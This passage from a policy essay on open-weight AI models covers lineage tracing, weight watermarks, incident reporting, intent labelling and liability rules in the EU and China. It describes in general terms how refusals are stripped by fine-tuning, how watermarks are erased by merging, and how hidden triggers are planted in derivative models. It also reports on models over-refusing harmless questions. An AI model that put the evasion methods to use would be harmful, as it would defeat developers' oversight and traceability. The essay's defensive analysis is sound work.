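A notice reaches more of the right people if someone can work out which models descend from the flawed one. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, do this without seeing the weights. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and any model derived from it tends to inherit the increase. For a set *P* of examples from one fine-tuning task, they compare models *f* and *m* by

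δ(*f* → *m*) = (1/|*P*|) Σ (*S*ₘ − *S*𝒻),

where *S* is the average log-probability that a model assigns to each token of the correct answer. If *f* is the parent of *m*, δ should be large for the one task that separates them and close to zero for every other task. Swapping the models reverses the sign, which shows which one came first. The order matters because a flaw passes from parent to child and not the other way.

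Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 family trees that they built from three base models. When they had the actual training examples, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing in a tree of seven models. The conditions were favourable because they knew every model in each tree and every task used, and they left out models merged from several parents.

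*modelDNA* handles merges by reading the weights directly. Merging roughly averages the parents' weights, so the merged model's fingerprint is roughly an average of the parents' fingerprints. The tool reads 100–300 megabytes of a medium-sized model's 15 gigabytes, and gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. Because it needs access to the weights, a clinic could check its own model in an afternoon, but the police could not check the gang's until they had seized the machine.

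Investigators may be able to trace an image generator to its base model from its output alone. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) describes a method that compares sets of images with the known fingerprints of base models. Given one set from a model in a certain family and one from a model outside it, the method rates the first as closer to the family 92% of the time. It usually traces lightly modified generators to their base, but rarely traces those heavily retrained on a new style. Offenders who fine-tune a generator extensively on abuse imagery may therefore be among the hardest to trace.

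### Watermarks in the weights

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. Software creates it by secretly choosing some of the tokens in the model's vocabulary and making them slightly more likely to appear. A company that runs a closed model can add the pattern as the model generates text. Anyone running an open model can switch that step off, so researchers have tried to build the watermark into the weights.

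Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for each token. To test a passage of *T* tokens, the developer computes

(1/*T*) Σ log(*p*ₘₐᵣₖₑ𝒹 / *p*ₒᵣᵢ𝓰ᵢₙₐₗ),

the average amount by which the marked model finds each token more likely than the original model does. The original last layer has to stay secret, since anyone who had it could subtract the watermark. The method therefore cannot protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

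At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written passages, the test detected at least 99% of passages from the unmodified model. Storing the weights at lower precision made almost no difference. When another model paraphrased the text, detection fell to 91% for one marked model and 79% for another. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, the ordinary instruction dataset, left detection at 100% on news-style text but reduced it to 70% on answers to instructions. Three rival methods scored between 9% and 71% on those answers.

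Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, found larger losses with other models and training data. After fine-tuning on a subject such as mathematics, detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% on that subject and 28–40% elsewhere. Merging models can also erase a watermark unintentionally, and Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models. Scharff and colleagues made watermarks more durable by simulating merges during training, but even with this method, developers cannot assume that a watermark will survive every change people make to a model.

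The clinic would thus weaken a watermark by accident, just as it weakened the model's refusals, and the gang could do so on purpose. Watermark detection also produces false alarms. Suppose an email provider scans a million messages, of which 10,000 come from the marked model. With 70% detection and 1% false alarms, it flags 7,000 of them along with 9,900 others, so most of the flagged messages did not come from the model. If fine-tuning has cut detection to 20%, only about one in six flagged messages did.

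| Method | What the investigator needs | Reported reliability | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogawa and colleagues' family trees | Probabilities from every model in the family | Right parent 74% of the time | Merged models, missing relatives |
| Image fingerprints | A set of images | Ranks family members correctly 92% of the time | Heavy retraining on a style |
| Text watermark, unmodified model | Text and the developer's detector | 99% or more | Detection drops after paraphrasing |
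| Text watermarks after instruction tuning | The same | 9–71% on answers to instructions | Further fine-tuning or merging |

Even a perfect watermark would identify only the model, not the person who used it. Millions of people may hold the weights, so investigators would still need bank records or a seized computer. Tse and colleagues say that tracing makes anonymous misuse harder. That is most plausible when few people have the weights, as happens early in a staged release. A developer could then give each partner a differently marked copy and find out who leaked one.

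For accidents, identifying the model may be enough. If a company sells a chatbot without disclosing what it runs on, a watermark could show that it uses the model with the dosing flaw, and the company would have good reason to cooperate. The Institute thinks the main obstacle to tracing is getting websites that distribute models to build tracing into their systems. Developers have shown little interest so far. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance methods in the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, although some developers may use them without reporting it.

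### Acting on the damage itself

Tse and colleagues define societal resilience as a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. Its sources, they say, include cybersecurity, checks on DNA orders and public education. They treat resilience as part of the decision to release a model, since one country may be able to absorb a risk that would overwhelm another. None of these measures requires access to the model. Like the guardrail that Baker and Haddon expected to save suicidal drivers as well as drunk ones, they can limit harm whatever the cause, but an attacker can look for targets that lack such protection.

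Software patching, for example, can limit damage whatever an attacker wants. Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. On 12 May, ransomware called WannaCry used that flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and it disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, found that every health service organisation WannaCry infected was running unpatched or unsupported software. The hospitals had 59 days to install the patch, and many had not. Faster AI-assisted attacks shorten the time defenders have to patch, and early access for defenders lengthens it.

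Fraud checks at banks show more clearly how criminals adapt. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, estimated that in 2023 British banks stopped £1.25 billion of unauthorised fraud, such as payments with stolen cards, and let £709 million through, which means they stopped about 64% by value. Criminals took another £460 million by persuading customers to make the payments themselves, as the fraud gang does. A check for stolen cards does little to stop this, because the real customer is using the real account.

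British banks also compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. This protects customers who mistype an account number, and it can expose a fraudster's account too. But a fraudster can tell the victim to expect a warning and ignore it, which doesn't happen when a customer simply makes a mistake.

An attacker can also choose the weakest target. Suppose ten banks handle equal numbers of payments and differ only in how many harmful ones they stop.

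| Protection | Accidental payments stopped | Fraud stopped if every criminal finds the weakest bank |
|---|---|---|
| Nine banks stop 90%, one stops 30% | 84% | 30% |
| The nine improve to 99% | 92% | 30% |
| Instead, the weakest improves to 90% | 90% | 90% |

Improving the nine strong banks is the best choice against accidents but does nothing against these criminals. Real criminals are less well informed, as the modest rates of displacement in crime research suggest, so the true figure for fraud would lie in between. Still, accidents depend mostly on the average level of protection, while attacks depend mostly on the lowest. This is a good argument for making the screening of DNA orders mandatory, as Tse and colleagues suggest. If most suppliers screened voluntarily, they would catch a careless researcher who ordered a dangerous sequence from one of them, but someone planning an attack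 would look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

Attackers can also strike on a holiday weekend or hit several hospitals at once, so that emergency departments run out of staff. Accidents are usually more spread out, but if a hundred clinics share a flawed model, the patients it harms may all arrive at hospitals in the same week. Spare hospital capacity helps in both cases.

Medical treatment depends least on intent. Doctors treat a dangerous dose of blood thinner much the same way whether the patient followed bad advice or someone else slipped it into a drink. They need to know the cause mainly to prevent a second dose. Intent matters much more when removing images from the internet. A hospital that publishes a patient's photograph by mistake will help take it down and won't post it again. Someone who publishes abusive images on purpose may upload them to another site the same evening, so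 the people removing them have to keep searching.

### Who would report an incident

All these responses start sooner if somebody reports the harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that no single organisation can see every sign of it. They cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A clinic running an open model on its own machine may have no such monitors, so it would rely on a nurse or a patient noticing the harm. In a fraud case the operator will not report it, so the evidence has to come from victims and their banks.

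The law requires few of these people to report anything. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that in May 2026 only the European Union, California and New York had rules requiring reports of AI incidents, with New York's due to take effect in 2027. The EU's rules cover companies that provide or deploy systems it classes as high-risk, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. These companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death and fifteen to report other serious incidents. The American laws cover only a handful of leading developers, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. If a clinic in Ohio used a chatbot that doubled a patient's dose, none of these laws would require the clinic to report it.

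People can also report voluntarily. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists the available forms, including public databases that accept reports about any developer and companies' own schemes for security flaws in their products. The public databases suit the clinic better because it may not know which developer's model it has. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely used system for reporting near misses, which other high-risk industries rely on. A nurse who catches a wrong dose before the patient takes it has found a flaw before it harmed anyone, but has no established place to report it.

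Most public databases of AI incidents depend on news stories, so they over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. The number of entries can also be misleading, because one entry may cover many cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and twelve for 2025. The twelve entries together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Even a reliable total would not show whether an increase occurred because chatbots had become more dangerous or because more people were using them.

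### Establishing intent afterwards

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, classifies 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other. MIT's *incident timeline*, which draws on the same reports, shows the intentional share rising every year from 2021 to 2025. Language models assigned these labels. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot with ten incidents in which the models agreed with two experts' joint verdict on cause, intent and timing at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. But the models and the experts read the same reports, so if a journalist had mistaken an attack for a malfunction, they could all have agreed on the wrong answer.

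Hospital records show how inaccurate such labels can be. *Assessment of the Accuracy of Firearm Injury Intent Coding* compared the official codes for 1,227 gun injuries at three American hospitals with the patients' full records. Of the 432 injuries coded as accidents, only 148 were accidents and 234 were assaults. Even with the full records, researchers could not determine intent in 55 cases, or about 4%. The AI database puts about 1% of its incidents in the "other" category, despite having much less evidence. News coverage may favour incidents with a clear cause, but some of the database's labels are probably guesses.

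Wrong labels also distort judgements about what works. Suppose a gun-safety programme halved the real accidents among those 432 cases, from 148 to 74, and changed nothing else. The official count would fall only from 432 to 358, or 17%, and the hospital might cancel an effective programme. *Variable Classification of Drug-Intoxication Suicides across US States* argues that nobody can properly design, target or evaluate prevention without valid data on deaths and their circumstances.

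Changing the default label would not solve this. *EMS injury cause codes more accurate than emergency department visit ICD-10-CM codes* describes proposals to code gun injuries of unstated intent as assaults or as undetermined, instead of as accidents. The first could overstate the number of assaults, and the second would leave more cases unexplained. The study found that ambulance records identified intent better than emergency department codes did. For an open model, the nearest equivalent is the records the operator saves at the time: the conversation, the exact version of the weights and a list of recent changes. The clinic can keep such records, but the gang has good reason to delete them.

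Some cases will still be unclear. Poisoning accounts for about half of American deaths of undetermined intent, according to *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, probably because an overdose can look the same whether or not the person meant to die. A chatbot's harmful answer can be just as ambiguous. If the clinic's model recommends a lethal dose, the cause may be careless fine-tuning or a trigger that someone planted in the derivative before the clinic downloaded it. Staff who assume an accident may repair the model's refusals and see it pass the usual tests with the trigger still in place. If they assume an attack, they may replace the file and call the police, but never warn other clinics that ordinary fine-tuning can cause the same failure. Until they know the cause, they need to take the model offline, preserve the evidence and investigate both possibilities.

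## Should the two kinds of harm be planned for separately?

Before a release, developers and governments have to decide how to divide money and effort without knowing whether accidents or deliberate misuse will cause harm. Two prominent plans separate the risks but not the remedies. Bengio and colleagues discuss malicious use and malfunctions in different parts of their report, but cover technical safeguards for both together. Tse and colleagues list misuse and accident risks separately, but arrange their remedies by stage, from before training to after release. The simple argument for separating the remedies too needs several corrections.

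### The case for separate plans

The argument has four steps:

1. Careless users do not try to defeat safeguards, and malicious users do.
2. Success against careless users therefore depends mainly on coverage (how many of them the safeguard reaches), and success against malicious users depends mainly on how much the safeguard costs to defeat.
3. Most of the safeguards that developers add to an open model are cheap to defeat.
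4. Developers and governments should therefore choose different measures for the two kinds of harm.

Refusals are one safeguard that is easy to defeat. Tse and colleagues point out that an attacker doesn't have to collect harmful examples for fine-tuning, because the model can be prompted to write them. If the whole argument is right, a guard model that is on by default is a good use of effort for clinics but a poor one against gangs, however accurate it is.

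### Lazy misusers and honest people who remove safeguards

Many people who want to do harm make little effort, as the interviews with paracetamol patients showed. Someone who wants a threatening letter may likewise give up after one refusal. A safeguard that is easy to remove can therefore prevent some harm, but probably less than the number of people it stops would suggest. For example, refusals might stop 40% of would-be misusers but prevent only 10% of the harm, because those who give up at the first refusal would have done less harm than those who persist.

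Honest people, however, often remove safeguards. Four in ten drivers got round the starter interlock, though none of them wanted a crash. The start-up founder turned off a guard model because it was slow. Prevention depends on whether someone removes the safeguard, and intent to cause harm does not always predict this.

| | Leaves the safeguard alone | Removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wants no harm | Clinic that keeps its guard model on | Founder who finds the guard model slow; hobbyist who writes fiction |
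| Wants harm | Fraudster who gives up after a refusal | Fraud gang |

How well a safeguard works on the people in the left-hand column depends on its coverage, while for those on the right it matters how hard the safeguard is to defeat. A planner who looked only at intent would treat the founder like the clinic and send both a warning, but the founder has already read one. A faster guard model would probably do more good, though it would do nothing about the gang.

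The clinic also belongs in the right-hand column once it has fine-tuned its model, because it accidentally removed the refusals. Özcan and colleagues add that standard evaluations often miss this kind of loss. The clinic needs a safeguard that survives ordinary fine-tuning, which is a much lower standard than surviving the gang's attempts to remove it.

### Measures that work on both

Some measures reduce both kinds of harm, so they don't need separate versions. Smaller packs of paracetamol, for example, seem to have prevented both suicides and accidental deaths. A one-day delay on payments to new recipients gives customers time to notice that they mistyped an account number or were deceived by fraudsters. The case for separate measures applies mainly to safeguards that the person running the model can remove.

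Coverage also matters for preventing misuse, but it means covering developers rather than users, because misusers can turn to the models of even a single developer without safeguards.

### Planning without knowing who the users are

A developer cannot publish one file for clinics and another for gangs, since it doesn't know who will download what. That might seem to rule out separate plans. DeepSeek's risk policy, which the company summarised publicly in December 2026, is an example of planning without reference to the user. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the policy sorts models into three levels:

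- At L1, the model's assessed risk is below that of the strongest model in a reference group of open models, and DeepSeek may publish the weights.
- At L2, the model matches or exceeds that strongest open model but stays below a reference group of frontier models, and publication requires extra conditions.
- At L3, DeepSeek will not publish the weights unless it has documented a safety margin between the model and its red lines.

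The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The first three mostly involve people who mean harm, and none of the four covers a clinic whose model gives bad advice about blood thinners. A plan that never mentions intent can still, in practice, deal mainly with misuse and do little about accidents.

A developer doesn't need to know any particular user's intentions to plan for both. It needs a rough idea of how much of the expected harm comes from misuse. Call that share *s*, and suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer can afford only one of two safeguards. A guard model switched on by default would prevent 70% of accidental harm and 5% of deliberate harm. Filtering the training data would prevent no accidental harm and 40% of deliberate harm. Filtering is the better choice if

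0.4*s* > 0.7(1 − *s*) + 0.05*s*,

which is true when *s* is above two-thirds.

Estimating *s* is difficult because it can depend mostly on rare disasters. Suppose everyday harm from a model comes to 1,000 units a year, 300 of them from misuse. Misuse is then 30% of the total, and the guard model is clearly the better choice. Now add a 1% chance of a biological attack that would cause a million units of harm. The expected harm from the attack is 10,000 units, which raises misuse to about 94% of the total and makes filtering the better choice. The developer's decision can therefore depend entirely on a probability that nobody can measure well. But a developer can usually afford both safeguards, and filtering costs little, so the calculation matters more for allocating staff time and testing budgets than for deciding whether to filter.

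The calculation also does not distinguish between types of misuse. A developer worried mainly about fraud would gain nothing from filtering out biology, even if *s* were 100%.

### Accidents that help attackers

An accident can also lead to misuse. If the clinic publishes its fine-tuned model for other clinics to use, the gang can download it and won't have to remove the refusals itself. On this view, any measure that protects the refusals in the clinic's model, such as adding ten refusal examples after training, also guards against misuse.

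That is true but matters little for popular models. People have already published thousands of derivatives without refusals, so one more from a clinic hardly changes what the gang can get. The objection is much stronger for a model that only a few people hold. If a developer shares the weights of an unreleased model with twenty security partners and one of them stores the file carelessly, that accident can give access to everyone the developer wanted to keep out. The staged release therefore depends on secure storage at those partners, which is a safeguard against accidents.

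Misuse can also lead to accidents. A clinic may download a modified model without knowing that someone has planted a hidden trigger in it. It may also choose a model with no refusals by mistake, because the model's name doesn't show that they are missing. If separate teams handled accidents and misuse, each would see only half of such a case.

### The same debate in injury prevention

Injury researchers have argued for decades over whether to treat accidents and violence as separate fields. Those working on accidents tended to deal with engineers and product regulators, while those working on violence dealt with the police, schools and social workers. In *Bridging the Gap* (2003), Larry Cohen and colleagues argued for combining the two, partly because accidents and violence share many risk factors. Alcohol, for example, contributes to crashes, drownings, assaults and suicides, so reducing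 heavy drinking could reduce all four.

Later work on drug deaths added a reason to plan for the two kinds of harm together. Ian Rockett and colleagues proposed a category called self-injury mortality, which combines recorded suicides with most drug deaths that coroners had classed as accidental or undetermined, because they did not think official records could reliably separate these deaths. If they are right, separate programmes for suicide and accidental overdose both rely on inaccurate counts.

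One argument for planning separately is that the two kinds of harm have different causes, so a better guardrail does nothing to stop a violent husband. Combining them also carries a political risk. In the mid-1990s some members of Congress tried to close the injury centre at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because they objected to its research on guns. The centre survived, but in 1996 Congress banned it from using injury prevention money to promote gun control and took away $2.6 million, the amount the centre had spent on gun research the year before. Researchers who studied falls and house fires had nearly lost their funding in a dispute about guns. Something similar could happen with AI if a safer default setting for fine-tuning tools were tied to a bill about biological weapons.

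Institutions have mostly settled on a compromise. The World Health Organization put injuries and violence in one department in 2000, and the American centre kept separate divisions for violence and unintentional injury within the same organization. Administrators found these arrangements workable, but that isn't evidence that either one prevents more injuries.

The arguments for merging apply better to investigating incidents than to testing. Weakened refusals and missing records of a model's ancestry contribute to both kinds of harm, so collecting separate incident reports for each makes little sense. But a retest with ordinary questions is adequate for accidental harm at the clinic and almost worthless against deliberate misuse by the gang, so a single test for both purposes would be inadequate for one of them.

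### A locked door in the wrong hands

The problems with joint planning discussed so far would, at worst, waste money. But a safeguard against one kind of harm can also make another kind worse. The best-known example comes from aviation.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors that lock from the inside. The designers of the Airbus A320's door also planned for accidents. If both pilots fell unconscious, a crew member could type an emergency code, and the door would open after a short delay. But a hijacker might force the code out of the crew, so a pilot could cancel the request with a switch that also disabled the keypad for several minutes.

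On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked him out and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Sixteen months earlier, the captain of a Mozambican airliner had locked out his co-pilot and crashed the plane, killing 33 people.

The door worked as designed in both cases. Its designers had planned for an accident inside the cockpit and an attack from outside. They had given the final say to whoever was inside, assuming that this person wanted the flight to land safely. Relying on a guard model on a downloaded copy similarly assumes that whoever runs the copy means well. Afterwards, the European regulator recommended that two crew members stay in the cockpit at all times, so that no one person would control the door. It later let airlines decide for themselves, and some dropped the rule. Opponents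 had argued that the rule created other risks because more people would go in and out of the cockpit.

The doors may still have been the right choice. Any comparison of the deaths they contributed to with the hijackings they deterred will make them look worse than it should, because only the deaths can be counted.

### Conflicts between safeguards for open models

Tamper resistance can hinder legitimate repairs. A model that resisted all fine-tuning would keep its refusals when a gang tried to remove them, but a clinic couldn't teach it to write letters or correct a fault in its advice. Researchers usually aim for a model that resists training only on hazardous subjects, which would hinder far fewer legitimate users. It would still hinder a hospital laboratory that needed to correct what the model says about handling a dangerous pathogen.

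The conflict is sharper with encryption locks. Tse and colleagues describe early work on encrypting a model's parameters so that people can run or modify it only after an authorised decryption step. Every repair would then need approval, and a developer that went bankrupt or lost interest could leave thousands of clinics with a model that nobody could fix. Tse and colleagues also want auditors to have full access to a model's weights and internal states, but a lock would make this harder for auditors the developer had not approved.

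Disclosing a hazard can inform attackers as well as users. Makers of ordinary software partly solve this by keeping the details of a flaw private until a patch is ready. This works less well for open models. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of SAC, 2026), a set of guidelines from China's main standards body for AI safety, lists the inability to repair every copy as a weakness specific to open models. It may therefore never become safe to publish the details. For some flaws, a developer could publish the symptom and the remedy while keeping the exact trigger private.

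Limits on access can slow defenders. According to Tse and colleagues, one benefit of open weights is that defenders can run a model on their own machines, adapt it, and use it to look for weaknesses or respond to an attack. A staged release gives this advantage first to vetted partners, who are usually large and already well defended. Few of the English hospitals that WannaCry hit would have been among these partners, so a staged release would have helped most of them only through the updates they installed.

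Refusals can also be so broad that honest users look for a derivative without them. This would be the most damaging of the conflicts, because it would move people from the group that a cheap safeguard protects into the group that has none. Suppose a model's refusals prevent 80% of accidental harm, and the developer broadens them so that they prevent 90%. If a share *d* of honest users leaves for a derivative with no refusals, the total falls below the original 80% when

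*d* > 1 − 0.8/0.9,

or about 11%. A modest improvement in refusals can't make up for many lost users.

There is good evidence that refusals have been too broad. In *XSTest* (2023), Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Llama 2, an early model, fully refused 38% of them. Developers have since worked on the problem.

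The evidence that this drives honest users away is much weaker. Eric Hartford, who published some of the first well-known models without refusals, defended them in a 2023 essay as useful for fiction and research, and argued that the owner of a computer should decide what it does. But his reasons for publishing the models don't tell us why other people downloaded them. Download counts don't distinguish someone who was refused an answer about medicine from someone who was refused help with a scam. The interlock is the best precedent, and it suggests that the effect could be large. A developer could learn more by narrowing the refusals in one version of a model and seeing whether fewer of its users move to stripped copies.

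### Who has to do what

Laws and guidelines on open models mostly assign duties by role. They rarely ask what a person intended until harm has occurred.

In the European Union, the duties fall on the provider of a general-purpose model. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice concentrates on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to later users, because an open model is so hard to monitor after release. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

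That test misses nearly everyone discussed here. The clinic's several thousand letters are a tiny fraction of any model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues needed up to 300 million tokens to retrain their filtered models on hazardous biology, after training the originals on 550 billion. For a model of a given size, the computing power needed is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the attack used about 0.05% of the original amount, some 600 times less than the threshold. The test is a poor guide to who has made a model dangerous, because it covers only people who have more or less built a new one. The clinic may still have duties under the EU's AI Act, which has separate rules for people who put a general-purpose system to a high-risk use.

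China's framework, from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of SAC, distinguishes mistaken use, abuse and malicious use, but it grades risks by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use, none of which depends on intent. It divides responsibility among developers, service providers and users, and has separate guidelines for developing, deploying, running and using a model. The clinic could find its duties under the last three. According to 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), companies are meant to build safety into every step from design to withdrawal, but the developer of an open model has no way to withdraw it.

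The Supreme People's Court gave Chinese courts more specific guidance in the same month, publishing an opinion on AI disputes on 7 September. *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (安, 2026) quotes its clause on open-source software. If someone provides code modules free of charge and publicly explains their functions and safety risks, a court may find that provider not liable when other people use them to infringe someone's rights. The drafters reasoned that free providers make no money from the licence and generally have little control over what others do, so they should owe a lighter duty of care. A law professor interviewed in *开源创新能有多大容错空间* (孙, 2026) reads the clause as protecting publishers whose projects third parties abuse. People who deliberately commit crimes with AI still face severe punishment.

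It isn't clear how far this protects developers of open models. The clause refers to code modules but doesn't mention weights, and it appears in the opinion's section on intellectual property. Many developers may also not have met its condition. A lawyer's analysis in 虎嗅网's *最高法发布人工智能纠纷案件意见 开源AI软件责任豁免需满足功能与风险披露要求* (2026) found that the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 disclaim responsibility but don't describe any risks. The analysis covered only licences, and a court might accept a warning in a model card instead.

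The exemption gives developers a reason to write better warnings, which help the clinic but make no difference to the gang. It gives them less reason to make safeguards harder to remove, although the court also told judges to consider the safety measures a developer had taken.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, published voluntary guidance in 2024. Tse and colleagues report that the guidance distinguishes model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers, each of which can reduce risk in different ways. The clinic and the gang are both adapters and application developers. The gang will ignore the guidance, which leaves the provider and the hosting service to act against the gang.

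| Scheme | How it assigns duties | Clinic | Gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU modifier rule | By the size of the change to a model | Too small a change to count | Too small a change to count |
| China's framework 3.0 | By role, with risk graded by setting, intelligence and scale | Guidelines for deployment, operation and use | Guidelines it will ignore |
| Supreme People's Court opinion | By disclosure and safety measures, for open-source providers | Developer's warning may shift responsibility to the clinic | Prosecution, if caught |
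| Partnership on AI guidance | By position in the supply chain | Advice for adapters and application developers | Only others can act |

These schemes are worst at handling the hobbyist who publishes a model without refusals. Such a person uses far too little computing power to become a provider in the EU and has no obligation to follow voluntary guidance. In China, a hobbyist who openly describes the model as having no safeguards has explained its function and its main risk, and might try to claim the exemption. Tse and colleagues accept that nobody has settled who is responsible when people modify an open model for harmful purposes. For now, the website that hosts the file is best placed to act.
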